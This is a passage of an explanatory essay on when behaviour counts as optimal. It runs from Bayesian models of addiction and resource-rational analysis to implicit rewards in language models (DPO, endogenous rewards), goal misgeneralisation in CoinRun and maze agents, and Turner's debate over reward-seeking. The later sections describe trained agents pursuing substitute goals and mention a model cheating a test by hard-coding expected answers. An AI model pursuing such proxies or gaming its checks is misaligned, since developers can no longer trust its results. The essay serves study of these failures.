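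They illustrate this with a game. A player holds an offer of between 9 and 35 pence and can accept it or wait. Each time she waits, an offer of 80 pence replaces it with probability $q$, or she loses it and wins nothing with probability $r$. Over the four or eight trials of a game, the loss becomes more likely and the high offer less likely. With an offer of 20 pence, waiting for one trial and then accepting whatever is there beats accepting now if

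$$80q + 20(1 - q - r) > 20, \quad \text{that is, if } r < 3q.$$

A player who thinks that $q$ is 0.1 and $r$ is 0.2 should wait, while one who thinks that $r$ is 0.4 should accept. Each choice is optimal given the player's beliefs, although at most one player has the odds right.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated players who differed in two beliefs. Players with little confidence that their plans would work accepted early and erratically. Players who underestimated the risk of losing the offer waited too long. Schwartenbeck and colleagues predict that people with addictions will both have little confidence in their plans and underestimate the risk. People with obsessive compulsive disorder may also accept early, in their case because they overestimate the risk.

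Hardly any pattern of choices could refute the general claim that addiction is optimal inference from some model. Schwartenbeck and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that any broken inference can be redescribed as the result of abnormal beliefs. Their specific prediction could fail, for example if patients' choices implied as much confidence as other people's. They offered it as a hypothesis supported by simulations and had not yet reported a test on patients.

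*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a review of the same approach, concedes that some behaviour comes from broken inference, with drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely examples. Choices alone cannot separate a person's model from the reasoning that uses it, just as they cannot separate Armstrong and Mindermann's reward from their planner. A researcher could try to separate model from reasoning by telling the player the true odds. If false odds were her only problem and she accepts the correction, she should then play well. If she still plays badly, that explanation fails unless someone attributes another strange belief to her.

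### Counting the cost of thinking

People have limited time and limited brains, so a standard that ignores these limits may condemn sensible shortcuts. In smell, for example, Griffiths and colleagues note that people have about 1,000 kinds of receptor and recognise thousands of odours, and that exact inference over all of them would take far too much computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, therefore put the cost of thinking into the criterion. Among the mental strategies $h$ that a brain can carry out, the best one maximises the expected value of the result minus the expected cost of the time and effort:

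$$h^* = \arg\max_{h} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{value}(h)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(h)\right].$$

Suppose a quiz contestant estimates the year of a battle by adjusting a date she knows, which is 16 years off. Each thought halves her expected error, to 8, 4, 2 and then 1 year. She stops after three thoughts. The third reduced her expected error by 2 years and a fourth would have reduced it by 1, so stopping there is optimal if the effort of a thought is as bad for her as 1 to 2 years of error. Stopping after two thoughts would have been optimal if that effort were as bad as 2 to 4 years of error. A psychologist who infers how much she minds the effort from where she stopped will therefore find her resource-rational wherever she stops.

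The account can be tested by changing the cost of thinking. If the cost of each thought doubles, the range of 1 to 2 becomes 2 to 4, and she should stop after two thoughts. If she still takes three, either the account is wrong or the experimenter did not really double the cost, which is a risk because nobody can directly measure how unpleasant she finds thinking. Lieder and colleagues reported in 2018 that people's estimates stayed closer to their starting point when the penalty for taking time was higher, and moved further from it when the penalty for errors was higher. So far, this supports only the direction of change that the account predicts. People who follow a rule of thumb to hurry when time is short would behave in the same way, so exact amounts are a better test.

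Lieder and Griffiths's method lets researchers revise the assumed strategies and costs when a prediction fails. Such revision is normal in science, but it leaves the method open to Gould and Lewontin's criticism unless researchers test each revised version on new data.

### Four safeguards

Researchers in both fields have found ways to make claims of optimality falsifiable. One is to fix the criterion before seeing the data. Rahnev and Denison recommend writing down the assumed likelihood, prior and cost function, and treating each plausible alternative as a separate model. This prevents a modeller from quietly adjusting the prior until the behaviour fits. A biologist who fixes the criterion in advance can still choose the wrong one.

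Another is to measure beliefs and costs separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as how long a man will live given his present age, and took the priors from real records of those quantities instead of adjusting them to the answers. A psychologist could distinguish the two walkers, who jump back from exactly the same things, by offering each an even bet on what is on the path. After the same glance, the walker who expects many snakes gives a snake a probability of 69% and should bet on one, while the walker who fears the bite gives it 20% and should bet on a stick.

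A third safeguard is to predict behaviour in new conditions, and the experiments with fast objects at low contrast show its value. Rival explanations must predict different behaviour in the new condition. Showing people more slow objects would have kept confirming the slow-speed prior.

The fourth approach is to compare the optimal model with non-optimal ones. *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* makes this comparison for a task in which people judged whether two line segments belonged to one continuous line. A rival model fitted their judgements better than the Bayesian model did. People were also less accurate than their noisy eyesight allowed. The researchers estimated that noise both from this task and from a separate one about height.

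If another model fits people's behaviour better than the optimal one, comparing a wider range of models can help explain why. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* combines three ways of making decisions with the presence or absence of sensory noise, an imprecise prior and occasional lapses of attention, giving 24 possible observers. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* uses a similar design to distinguish people who follow the wrong strategy from people who follow the right one but calculate imprecisely. Training might correct a wrong strategy but may do little for people who already follow the right one.

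## Language models as optimal for a reward they were never given

Psychologists have to infer a person's decision rule from a limited number of choices. Researchers studying a language model have more information, because the model computes a probability for everything it might write next, and a short formula turns those probabilities into a reward.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token $a$ in its vocabulary, it computes a number called a logit, $l(s,a)$, which depends on the text so far, $s$. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities:

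$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{l(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{l(s,b)/\beta}} .$$

A soft-optimal policy at temperature $\beta$ has the same formula, with action values in place of logits. An analyst can therefore treat the model's logits as action values and compute an implicit reward for which the model's behaviour is soft-optimal.

### Preference training without a reward model

The idea came from an engineering shortcut. Developers often improve a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model, a network that scores each response, to predict people's choices. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving far from a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before this stage.

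The reward model relies on an assumption about how people choose, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Like the noisy judges in Skalse and colleagues' comparison, people who follow this formula make more mistakes when the two rewards are close.

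*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually shortened to DPO, that does without the separate reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, has four steps:

1. Write down the soft-optimal policy for a reward $r$ and a penalty of weight $\beta$ for leaving the reference model: $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.
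2. Solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
3. Substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. This matters because nobody could compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response.
4. Replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

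The quantity that plays the part of the reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

A response has a positive reward if training made it more likely and a negative one if training made it less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 between two responses means that training multiplied the odds between them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Over a hundred tokens, that is a change of about 10% per token.

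In DPO, training fits the implicit reward to people's choices, which connects it to what they want. Anyone can test the reward on choices held back from training. But step 2 works for any two models that assign probabilities to the same responses, even if nobody collected any preferences.

### From whole responses to single tokens

The DPO derivation treats a complete response as one choice, although the model makes hundreds of choices along the way. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, redo the derivation for single tokens. The state $s$ is now the prompt plus everything written so far, and choosing a token $a$ leads with certainty to the state $s'$ in which $a$ has joined the text. There is no discounting. The value of a state is $V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$, and the value of a token, $Q^*$, combines its own reward with everything that follows:

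$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(s'),$$

where $V^*$ is zero once the response has ended. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each reward function goes with exactly one $Q^*$ and each $Q^*$ with exactly one reward function. An analyst can thus take any model's logits, call them $Q^*$, and solve for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = l(s,a) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) - V(s').$$

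They conclude that a language model is "always" soft-optimal for some reward on tokens.

The argument does not depend on whether the network has been trained. A network with random parameters writes gibberish, and the same equation gives a reward for which that gibberish is soft-optimal. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the logarithms are always finite. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward need not be smooth or well behaved.

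The logits also contain a number that the behaviour does not fix. Suppose a model can begin its reply with "Sure" or "Sorry", and someone adds 5 to every logit it computes for the token right after "Sure". The softmax cancels the addition, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But $V$ after "Sure" goes up by 5, so the reward for writing "Sure" goes down by 5 and the reward for the next token goes up by 5. Two analysts, each given one set of logits, would disagree about how the reward is divided between the words but agree about the total for the whole reply, because the change is potential-based shaping. Rafailov and colleagues prove that all rewards related in this way lead to the same preferences between complete responses to a prompt.

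*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the identity more cautiously, as a reason to look inside models for neurons that predict how well a response will turn out. It presents the soft-optimal formulas explicitly as motivation, not proof. It looks for neurons that predict the chance that the model, continuing from a half-finished solution, will end with a correct answer. Someone has to define what counts as correct before anyone can measure that chance by letting the model finish many times.

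### One model, three answers

A model answers a question with A (probability 0.6), B (0.3) or C (0.1). We set the temperature to 1 and define the reward of each answer as the logarithm of its probability under the model. The table compares the model with two other policies.

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Always A | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
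| Each answer equally often | −1.34 | 1.10 | −0.24 |

The model has the highest total, as the theory requires. But always answering A would earn a higher expected reward, so the model is not optimal by that measure alone.

Now suppose the analyst measures the same model against a reference that gives the answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Model | Reference | Reward from log-probability | Reward relative to the reference |
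|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.51 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.20 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0 |

B is now the best answer and A the worst, although the model has not changed and still gives A twice as often as B. The analyst also chooses the temperature. If she sets it at 2 instead of 1, every reward doubles and the model is still soft-optimal.

The two rewards disagree about A and B, but the complete criteria do not. For any policy $\rho$, expected reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference is

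$$\sum_a \rho(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \sum_a \rho(a) \log \frac{\rho(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = -\sum_a \rho(a) \log \frac{\rho(a)}{\pi(a)} .$$

The reference cancels, leaving minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\rho$ from the model's own policy $\pi$. The entropy bonus gives the same expression, so always answering A scores −0.51 either way. Under both criteria, a policy scores higher the more closely it resembles the model, so the model itself gets the top score of 0. This is the 1-or-0 construction adapted to a policy that uses randomness. The analyst's choice of reference only determines how this fitted criterion is divided between reward and penalty.

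That choice can still be sensible. If the reference is the model before some stage of training, the second reward measures what that stage changed. In the example, the stage tripled the frequency of B. The level of the reward is harder to interpret. Its average over the reference's answers is $0.8 \times (-0.29) + 0.1 \times 1.10 + 0.1 \times 0 = -0.12$, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this average is negative for any model that differs from its reference. When developers create the reference by first training on the preferred responses alone, as they often do, the implicit reward of preferred responses tends to fall during DPO, even while its margin over the reward of rejected responses grows.

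### A reward from next-token prediction alone

DPO needs people's preferences. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that a useful reward is already present in any model that developers have trained only to predict the next token of existing text. They call it the endogenous reward. Their derivation treats the people who wrote the text as experts whose reward inverse reinforcement learning might recover:

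1. Next-token prediction looks for the policy that makes the training text most probable, which means maximising the sum of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over every token $a$ in the text and the passage $s$ before it.
2. One method of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the values $Q$ that maximise the sum of $Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}$ over the same tokens. Here $\alpha$ is the temperature.
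3. That expression equals $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the softmax probability of $a$. Both procedures therefore maximise the same thing, and the logits of a model that solves the first problem also solve the second.
4. Subtracting the value of the next state gives the reward for one token: $\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$.
5. Over a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the intermediate values cancel and leave $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$.

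The endogenous reward of a response is its log-probability plus a number that depends only on the prompt. This is the first reward in the three-answer example. Li and colleagues observe that a response that occurs often in the training data will get a high reward.

The derivation is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because this method of inverse reinforcement learning was already a way of fitting probabilities to text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a related method as next-token prediction plus a term that compares the values of successive states, and reports that the resulting models write more varied text. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) gives the training a different reward by treating each token as a complete episode, so the reward depends only on that token and the text before it. No one could tell from the training text which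 of these descriptions is right, because the same text and the same loss fit all of them.

### What the guarantees assume

Li and colleagues also prove that the endogenous reward is close to the right one, and here they need an assumption about people. They suppose that the writers of the training text were soft-optimal for some true reward $r^*$. They then grant that nobody could recover $r^*$ exactly, even with perfect knowledge of the writers' policy, because many rewards lead to the same policy. The theorem concerns comparisons instead. For two responses of $H$ tokens to the same prompt, the preference probabilities under $\hat r$ and under $r^*$ differ by at most

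$$\frac{\alpha H}{2}\, \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the model's log-probability and the writers' for any token in any context.

This condition is hard to meet. At a temperature of 1 and a length of 1,000 tokens, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives a limit of 5, which is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001. The condition also covers tokens that hardly anyone would write. If writers use a token once in a trillion times and the model assigns it a probability of one in a million, that token alone makes $\varepsilon$ at least 13.8.

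The assumption about writers is a bigger problem. Soft-optimal writers produce better answers more often than worse ones, so frequency effectively measures quality. Suppose 60% of casual writers name Sydney as the capital of Australia, 30% name Canberra and 10% name Melbourne. A model that copies them perfectly has an endogenous reward that ranks Sydney first. These writers are soft-optimal for that reward, but it is not the standard they would accept if someone showed them an atlas. Writers also differ in what they want. If half of a forum's members write to inform and half to provoke, their combined output is soft-optimal for a reward that no member has.

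A second theorem covers further training of the model on its own endogenous reward. This training changes the model even though it is already soft-optimal for that reward, because the new policy in the theorem maximises plain expected reward, without the entropy bonus. In the three-answer example, the model would always answer A, raising its expected reward from −0.90 to −0.51.

Li and colleagues prove that the original model's shortfall under the true reward has an upper limit that grows with $H^2\varepsilon$, while the new policy's limit grows with $H\varepsilon$. If responses become ten times longer, the first limit grows a hundredfold and the second tenfold. These are worst-case limits, so the new policy is not necessarily better in a particular case. They also assume that the writers are soft-optimal. With the writers in the Australian example, the extra training would turn a model that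 says Sydney 60% of the time into one that always says it. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a model might reward itself for false statements that match its learned patterns. They add that developers can't repeat the procedure for further gains, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward they would extract from it.

### A claim that the reward is unique

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, make a stronger claim. They accept that two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by potential-based shaping. But they argue that a language model has to make its probabilities add up to 1 at every step, that this requirement pins down the potential, and that the endogenous reward is therefore the unique reward of minimal norm that fits the data. (A norm is a measure of the overall size of a set of numbers.)

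The argument is wrong that normalisation removes the ambiguity, because normalisation causes it. The softmax normalises the probabilities but does not determine the overall level of the logits, so adding 5 to every logit after "Sure" did not change what the model wrote.

A properly stated minimal-norm condition could pick out a single reward, but Chen and colleagues neither define a norm nor show that the endogenous reward minimises one. Different norms can select different rewards. In the three-answer example, adding any constant to all three log-probabilities gives another reward that fits. Minimising the sum of squares gives rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, while minimising the largest absolute value gives 0.90, 0.20 and −0.90. This difference is harmless for a single choice of answer, since the two sets differ only by a constant. In a longer text, however, the analyst can add a different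 constant after each token, so the norm helps determine which tokens get the credit.

Even a properly stated condition would be a convention, like Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule, which selects a single reward without any evidence that the agent has it. Chen and colleagues go on to claim that the extracted reward converges to the one that generated the training text, though Li and colleagues had conceded that this is impossible.

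In the body of their paper, Chen and colleagues are much less favourable to this reward, describing it as a measure of statistical likelihood that does not capture whether a chain of reasoning is sound. Their own method samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those whose final answers pass a check, and rewards steps that agree with the solutions kept. The model they started from solved 46.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Training on the endogenous reward brought this to 53.9%, and their method brought it to 65.2%. The check on final answers is an ordinary stated criterion, so the improvement from their method is no evidence that the unstated criterion was right.

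### How well extracted rewards match human judgements

A random network is as soft-optimal for its implicit reward as a well-trained model is for its own, but the random network's reward should rank responses no better than chance. Predicting people's judgements is therefore a real test of an extracted reward, because the reward can fail it.

Li and colleagues ran such a test on RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is better. They took the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, and counted how often the better response had the higher reward. The table compares this reward with the best trained reward model they tested and with another reward from the same Qwen model, the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct.

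| Source of the reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| Best trained reward model | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 64.6% |

The endogenous reward does about as well as the trained one overall, with a large lead in chat and small deficits elsewhere. Its 0.1-point lead in the average is negligible. The table is also not quite consistent, because the averages over subjects and over difficulty levels are equal for the trained model but are 71.5% and 70.2% for the endogenous reward. In maths and code, every score in the table is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to 100%. Qwen's developers had also trained this model on people's preferences after next-token prediction, so its score does not show what next-token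 prediction achieves alone.

The first and third rows come from the same model. Li and colleagues count the "Yes" method as a special case of their own, with a different prompt and a one-token response, and the two versions differ by more than 24 points in chat. Instructions make an even larger difference. In another test, they gave the model a description of one of four fields before extracting the reward. The model picked the preferred academic answer 76.9% of the time with the academic description, but only 32.0% with the literature and art description, which is well below chance. On literature and art questions, the latter description reached 63.0%. They regard this sensitivity as an advantage, since a user can adjust the reward by writing a sentence. It also means that "the model's reward" is incomplete unless the prompt is specified.

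Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model built for mathematics, on its own endogenous reward. Its average score over five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain on a single test was from 12.1% to 22.8%, and the smallest was from 19.0% to 20.4%. The researchers describe the results as preliminary. In the example they print, the original model drifted into nonsense and then into computer code, so the extra training may have helped mainly by reducing such rambling. They do not report a comparison with a model that simply chose its most likely answers more often, which would show how much the reward contributed.

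Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. They took a correct summary and changed the salary to 250,000 and the position to a management one. The token-by-token reward identified both false statements, although the training had only compared whole summaries. The illustration is striking but rests on a handful of examples.

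In the other experiment, the program tracked several candidate summaries at once and searched for one with a high probability, which in DPO amounts to searching for a high reward. With five candidates, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-chosen ones rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the share fell. The implicit reward was a fair guide only while the search stayed near the model's usual behaviour.

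*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used inverse reinforcement learning to extract reward functions from language models, rather than treating a model's probabilities as the reward. The models were of several sizes and had been trained to avoid toxic language. The extracted reward functions predicted people's preferences with up to 85% accuracy, a result the researchers could check because they already knew the training goal. Other reward functions could be equally accurate, however. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that included five of the same researchers, criticises existing methods for giving a single overconfident estimate or ignoring this ambiguity, and proposes a Bayesian method instead.

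### Why implicit rewards can fail on a paraphrase

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well its models would handle unfamiliar inputs, compared with models trained on an explicit reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) study a closely related question about the rewards themselves in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compare explicit and implicit reward models that start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden representation, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response, while the implicit model's score is $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

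In a simple experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds learned this perfectly. The researchers then reworded the responses without changing their meaning. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

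To explain this, Razin and colleagues work out how one step of training on a pair changes the reward of some other response. For an explicit model, the change depends on how similar the responses' hidden representations are, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. For an implicit model, it also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens. If they use different words that are interchangeable, raising the reward of one response can lower the reward of the other. For example, training that makes "I agree" more probable can make "that's right" less probable, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

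They also prove a result for a simplified case where responses are one token long and training does not change the hidden representations. On pairs of tokens absent from the training data, the implicit model scores exactly 50% throughout training. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if its representations are well organised.

Larger experiments with six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave a more mixed picture. The table shows average accuracy.

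| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones on both tests that mainly changed the wording, as the theory predicts. The gap was 6 points on the reworded chat and 47 points on maths from another collection, which Razin and colleagues also count as a change of wording. They attribute the 11-point gap on similar chat to wording too, since that is the main way new responses there differ from the training data. But when the subject changed from chat to maths and code, the implicit models did better by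 10 points, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to later work. The word "poor" in their title is therefore too general. These results don't contradict Li and colleagues' scores, because the endogenous reward comes from a model that hasn't been further trained on pairs.

Other researchers had suggested that implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones because they have to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on correct and incorrect routes, the implicit models told them apart in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models. Yet the implicit models never produced a correct route when asked, even for the networks in the training data.

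The formula for the implicit reward explains how both can be true. To rank correct routes above incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$, a model only has to raise the probability of the correct routes by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference produces a correct route one time in a billion and $\delta$ equals $\beta$, the trained model can rank every pair correctly while producing a correct route fewer than three times in a billion. This model is soft-optimal for a reward that is higher for every correct route than for any incorrect one, so an analyst who knew the reward but not the reference would expect the model to solve the puzzle.

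## What follows when a trained system is called optimal

An analyst who extracts an implicit reward from a language model and calls the model optimal for it has fitted the reward to the behaviour. Other people use the same words for stronger claims. Suppose a machine in a parcel depot sends every parcel for Leeds down chute 4, and someone calls it optimal for a reward. The speaker could mean any of these:

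1. The reward is fitted. Someone constructed it from the machine's movements so that those movements maximise it.
2. The machine attains the reward. The depot's managers decided beforehand to count correctly sorted parcels, and no available policy sorts more of them in this depot.
3. The machine pursues the reward. It works towards getting parcels onto the right lorries, so if the managers swapped chutes 4 and 5, it would send the Leeds parcels down chute 5.

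The table shows what a listener may infer from each claim.

| Claim | New situations | Mistakes | Motives | Whether the behaviour is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is fitted | Nothing | Impossible by this standard | Nothing | Nothing |
| The system attains the reward | The same success only where nothing relevant has changed | None here, possible elsewhere | Little, since other goals can produce the same behaviour | As good as the reward, in this environment |
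| The system pursues the reward | It will probably keep trying | Possible, through false beliefs or lack of skill | It aims at the reward, perhaps as a means to something else | Depends on the reward, and skill makes a bad one worse |

A machine could score perfectly on the managers' count without pursuing a goal. It might only have memorised "Leeds, chute 4", in which case it would fail as soon as the chutes changed. A system can also pursue a goal without behaving optimally, as a beginner at chess does when they try for checkmate but lose most games.

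### High reward in training, a different goal afterwards

A trained system can attain a reward without pursuing it. In one form of this, called goal misgeneralisation, the system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them for something other than the reward its developers trained it on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations.

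Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and scores only by touching a coin, which is worth 10 points. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually went past the coin to the end of the level.

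A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end give the same score on every training level, so more training on those levels could never penalise an agent for pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to the right-hand end. To check, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. But another part of the same program, the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so "the reward this program learned" does not refer to a single reward.

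Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and compared their trained agent with a program that switched at random between three ways of moving right. The agent reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and the random program reached it in 55.50%. The trained agent apparently collected most of its coins because they lay in its path.

The comparison also raises a doubt about whether the agent pursued any goal. A reflex to move right and dodge obstacles would produce much the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires goal-directed behaviour, which they measure with Orseau, McGill and Legg's method of comparing agents and devices. They applied this measure only to scripted paths in a small grid world. They calculated a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's former location came from an agent, and about 7% for a path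 that mostly wandered. For CoinRun they claim only that a plausible substitute goal exists. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the agent did not pursue the coin than that it pursued something else.

### How much variety training needs

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

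Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that needs no reward information from the new levels. It uses unlabelled images from those levels to generate two rewards that both fit the training data. After a person chose the correct reward, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards, without a person choosing, reached it in 65.42%. Outsiders cannot easily check the results because the method belongs to the researchers' own company, which has not published how it works.

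*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training may not rule out a substitute goal if few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. A policy that always pursues the substitute is optimal in the other 99% and loses at most 1 in each of the rest, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. A developer who accepts any policy within 0.01 of the optimum may get this one, and it may do very badly if the two goals call for different behaviour in nearly all the levels where it is used.

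The theorem shows only that this can happen. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In similar mazes where a dish usually marked the cheese, separating the two in about 1% of the mazes was enough to stop mice from going to the dish instead of the cheese.

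Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by changing the criterion. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, whereas they minimise the largest regret on any level. Regret is the gap between a policy's return on a level and the return of the best policy for that level. An adversary program searches for the levels where the mouse's regret is highest, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose levels with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best by this criterion is also within 0.01 of the best average return on any mix of the levels.

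Regret-based training makes "optimal" more informative about new situations because the criterion already covers them. It requires a correct reward in the rare levels and some way to generate them, and levels the criterion doesn't cover remain unprotected. The adversaries that choose levels are also imperfect in practice. Several regret-based methods kept the mouse heading for the cheese when only 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, where ordinary training failed. But in a more complicated game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

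### Whether reward becomes the goal

Reinforcement learning algorithms search for policies with high reward, so it is tempting to conclude that they produce systems that want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is in general not what trained systems optimise. His argument is about what reward does during training. In a common family of algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, the basic update to the network's parameters $\theta$ is

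$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes action $a$ more probable in state $s$. Training moves the parameters along this gradient, scaled by the return $G$ that followed the action and a small number $\eta$. A high return therefore makes the action more likely in similar states. But $G$ appears only in the training rule. The network takes in $s$ and produces action probabilities, and it can do so without representing reward.

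Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to the bin, and those probably concerned rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button changes its parameters. In Turner's view, knowing this gives the robot no reason to press the button itself, and perhaps a reason not to, since pressing it could make the robot care less about rubbish.

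Turner answers the common reply that training selects for reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the end of a CoinRun level. Evolution, for example, selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce people who mainly pursue it.

One objection is that Turner's argument covers too few algorithms. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. This is right about programs that predict the reward of each plan and choose the plan with the highest, such as the simulated bird in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Turner limited his analysis to methods that do not plan with a model of the environment, and he accepts that a theoretical agent like AIXI would pursue reward.

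Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "goal" can mean either the training signal or a state the system tries to bring about, as *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out. During training, a system learns from the signal and chooses actions. Afterwards it only chooses actions, whereas people keep doing both.

The strongest objection concerns language models. Unlike a robot that starts with random parameters, a language model has already read about rewards, graders and AI systems that try to please them before reinforcement learning begins. It may reason about what the grader will reward within the first hours of training, and if that reasoning leads to high scores, training will strengthen it. Turner now accepts this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a model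 that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. He distinguishes such a model from one that cheats on a test by writing the expected answers into its code, which can be a learned shortcut.

### Testing whether models aim at their graders

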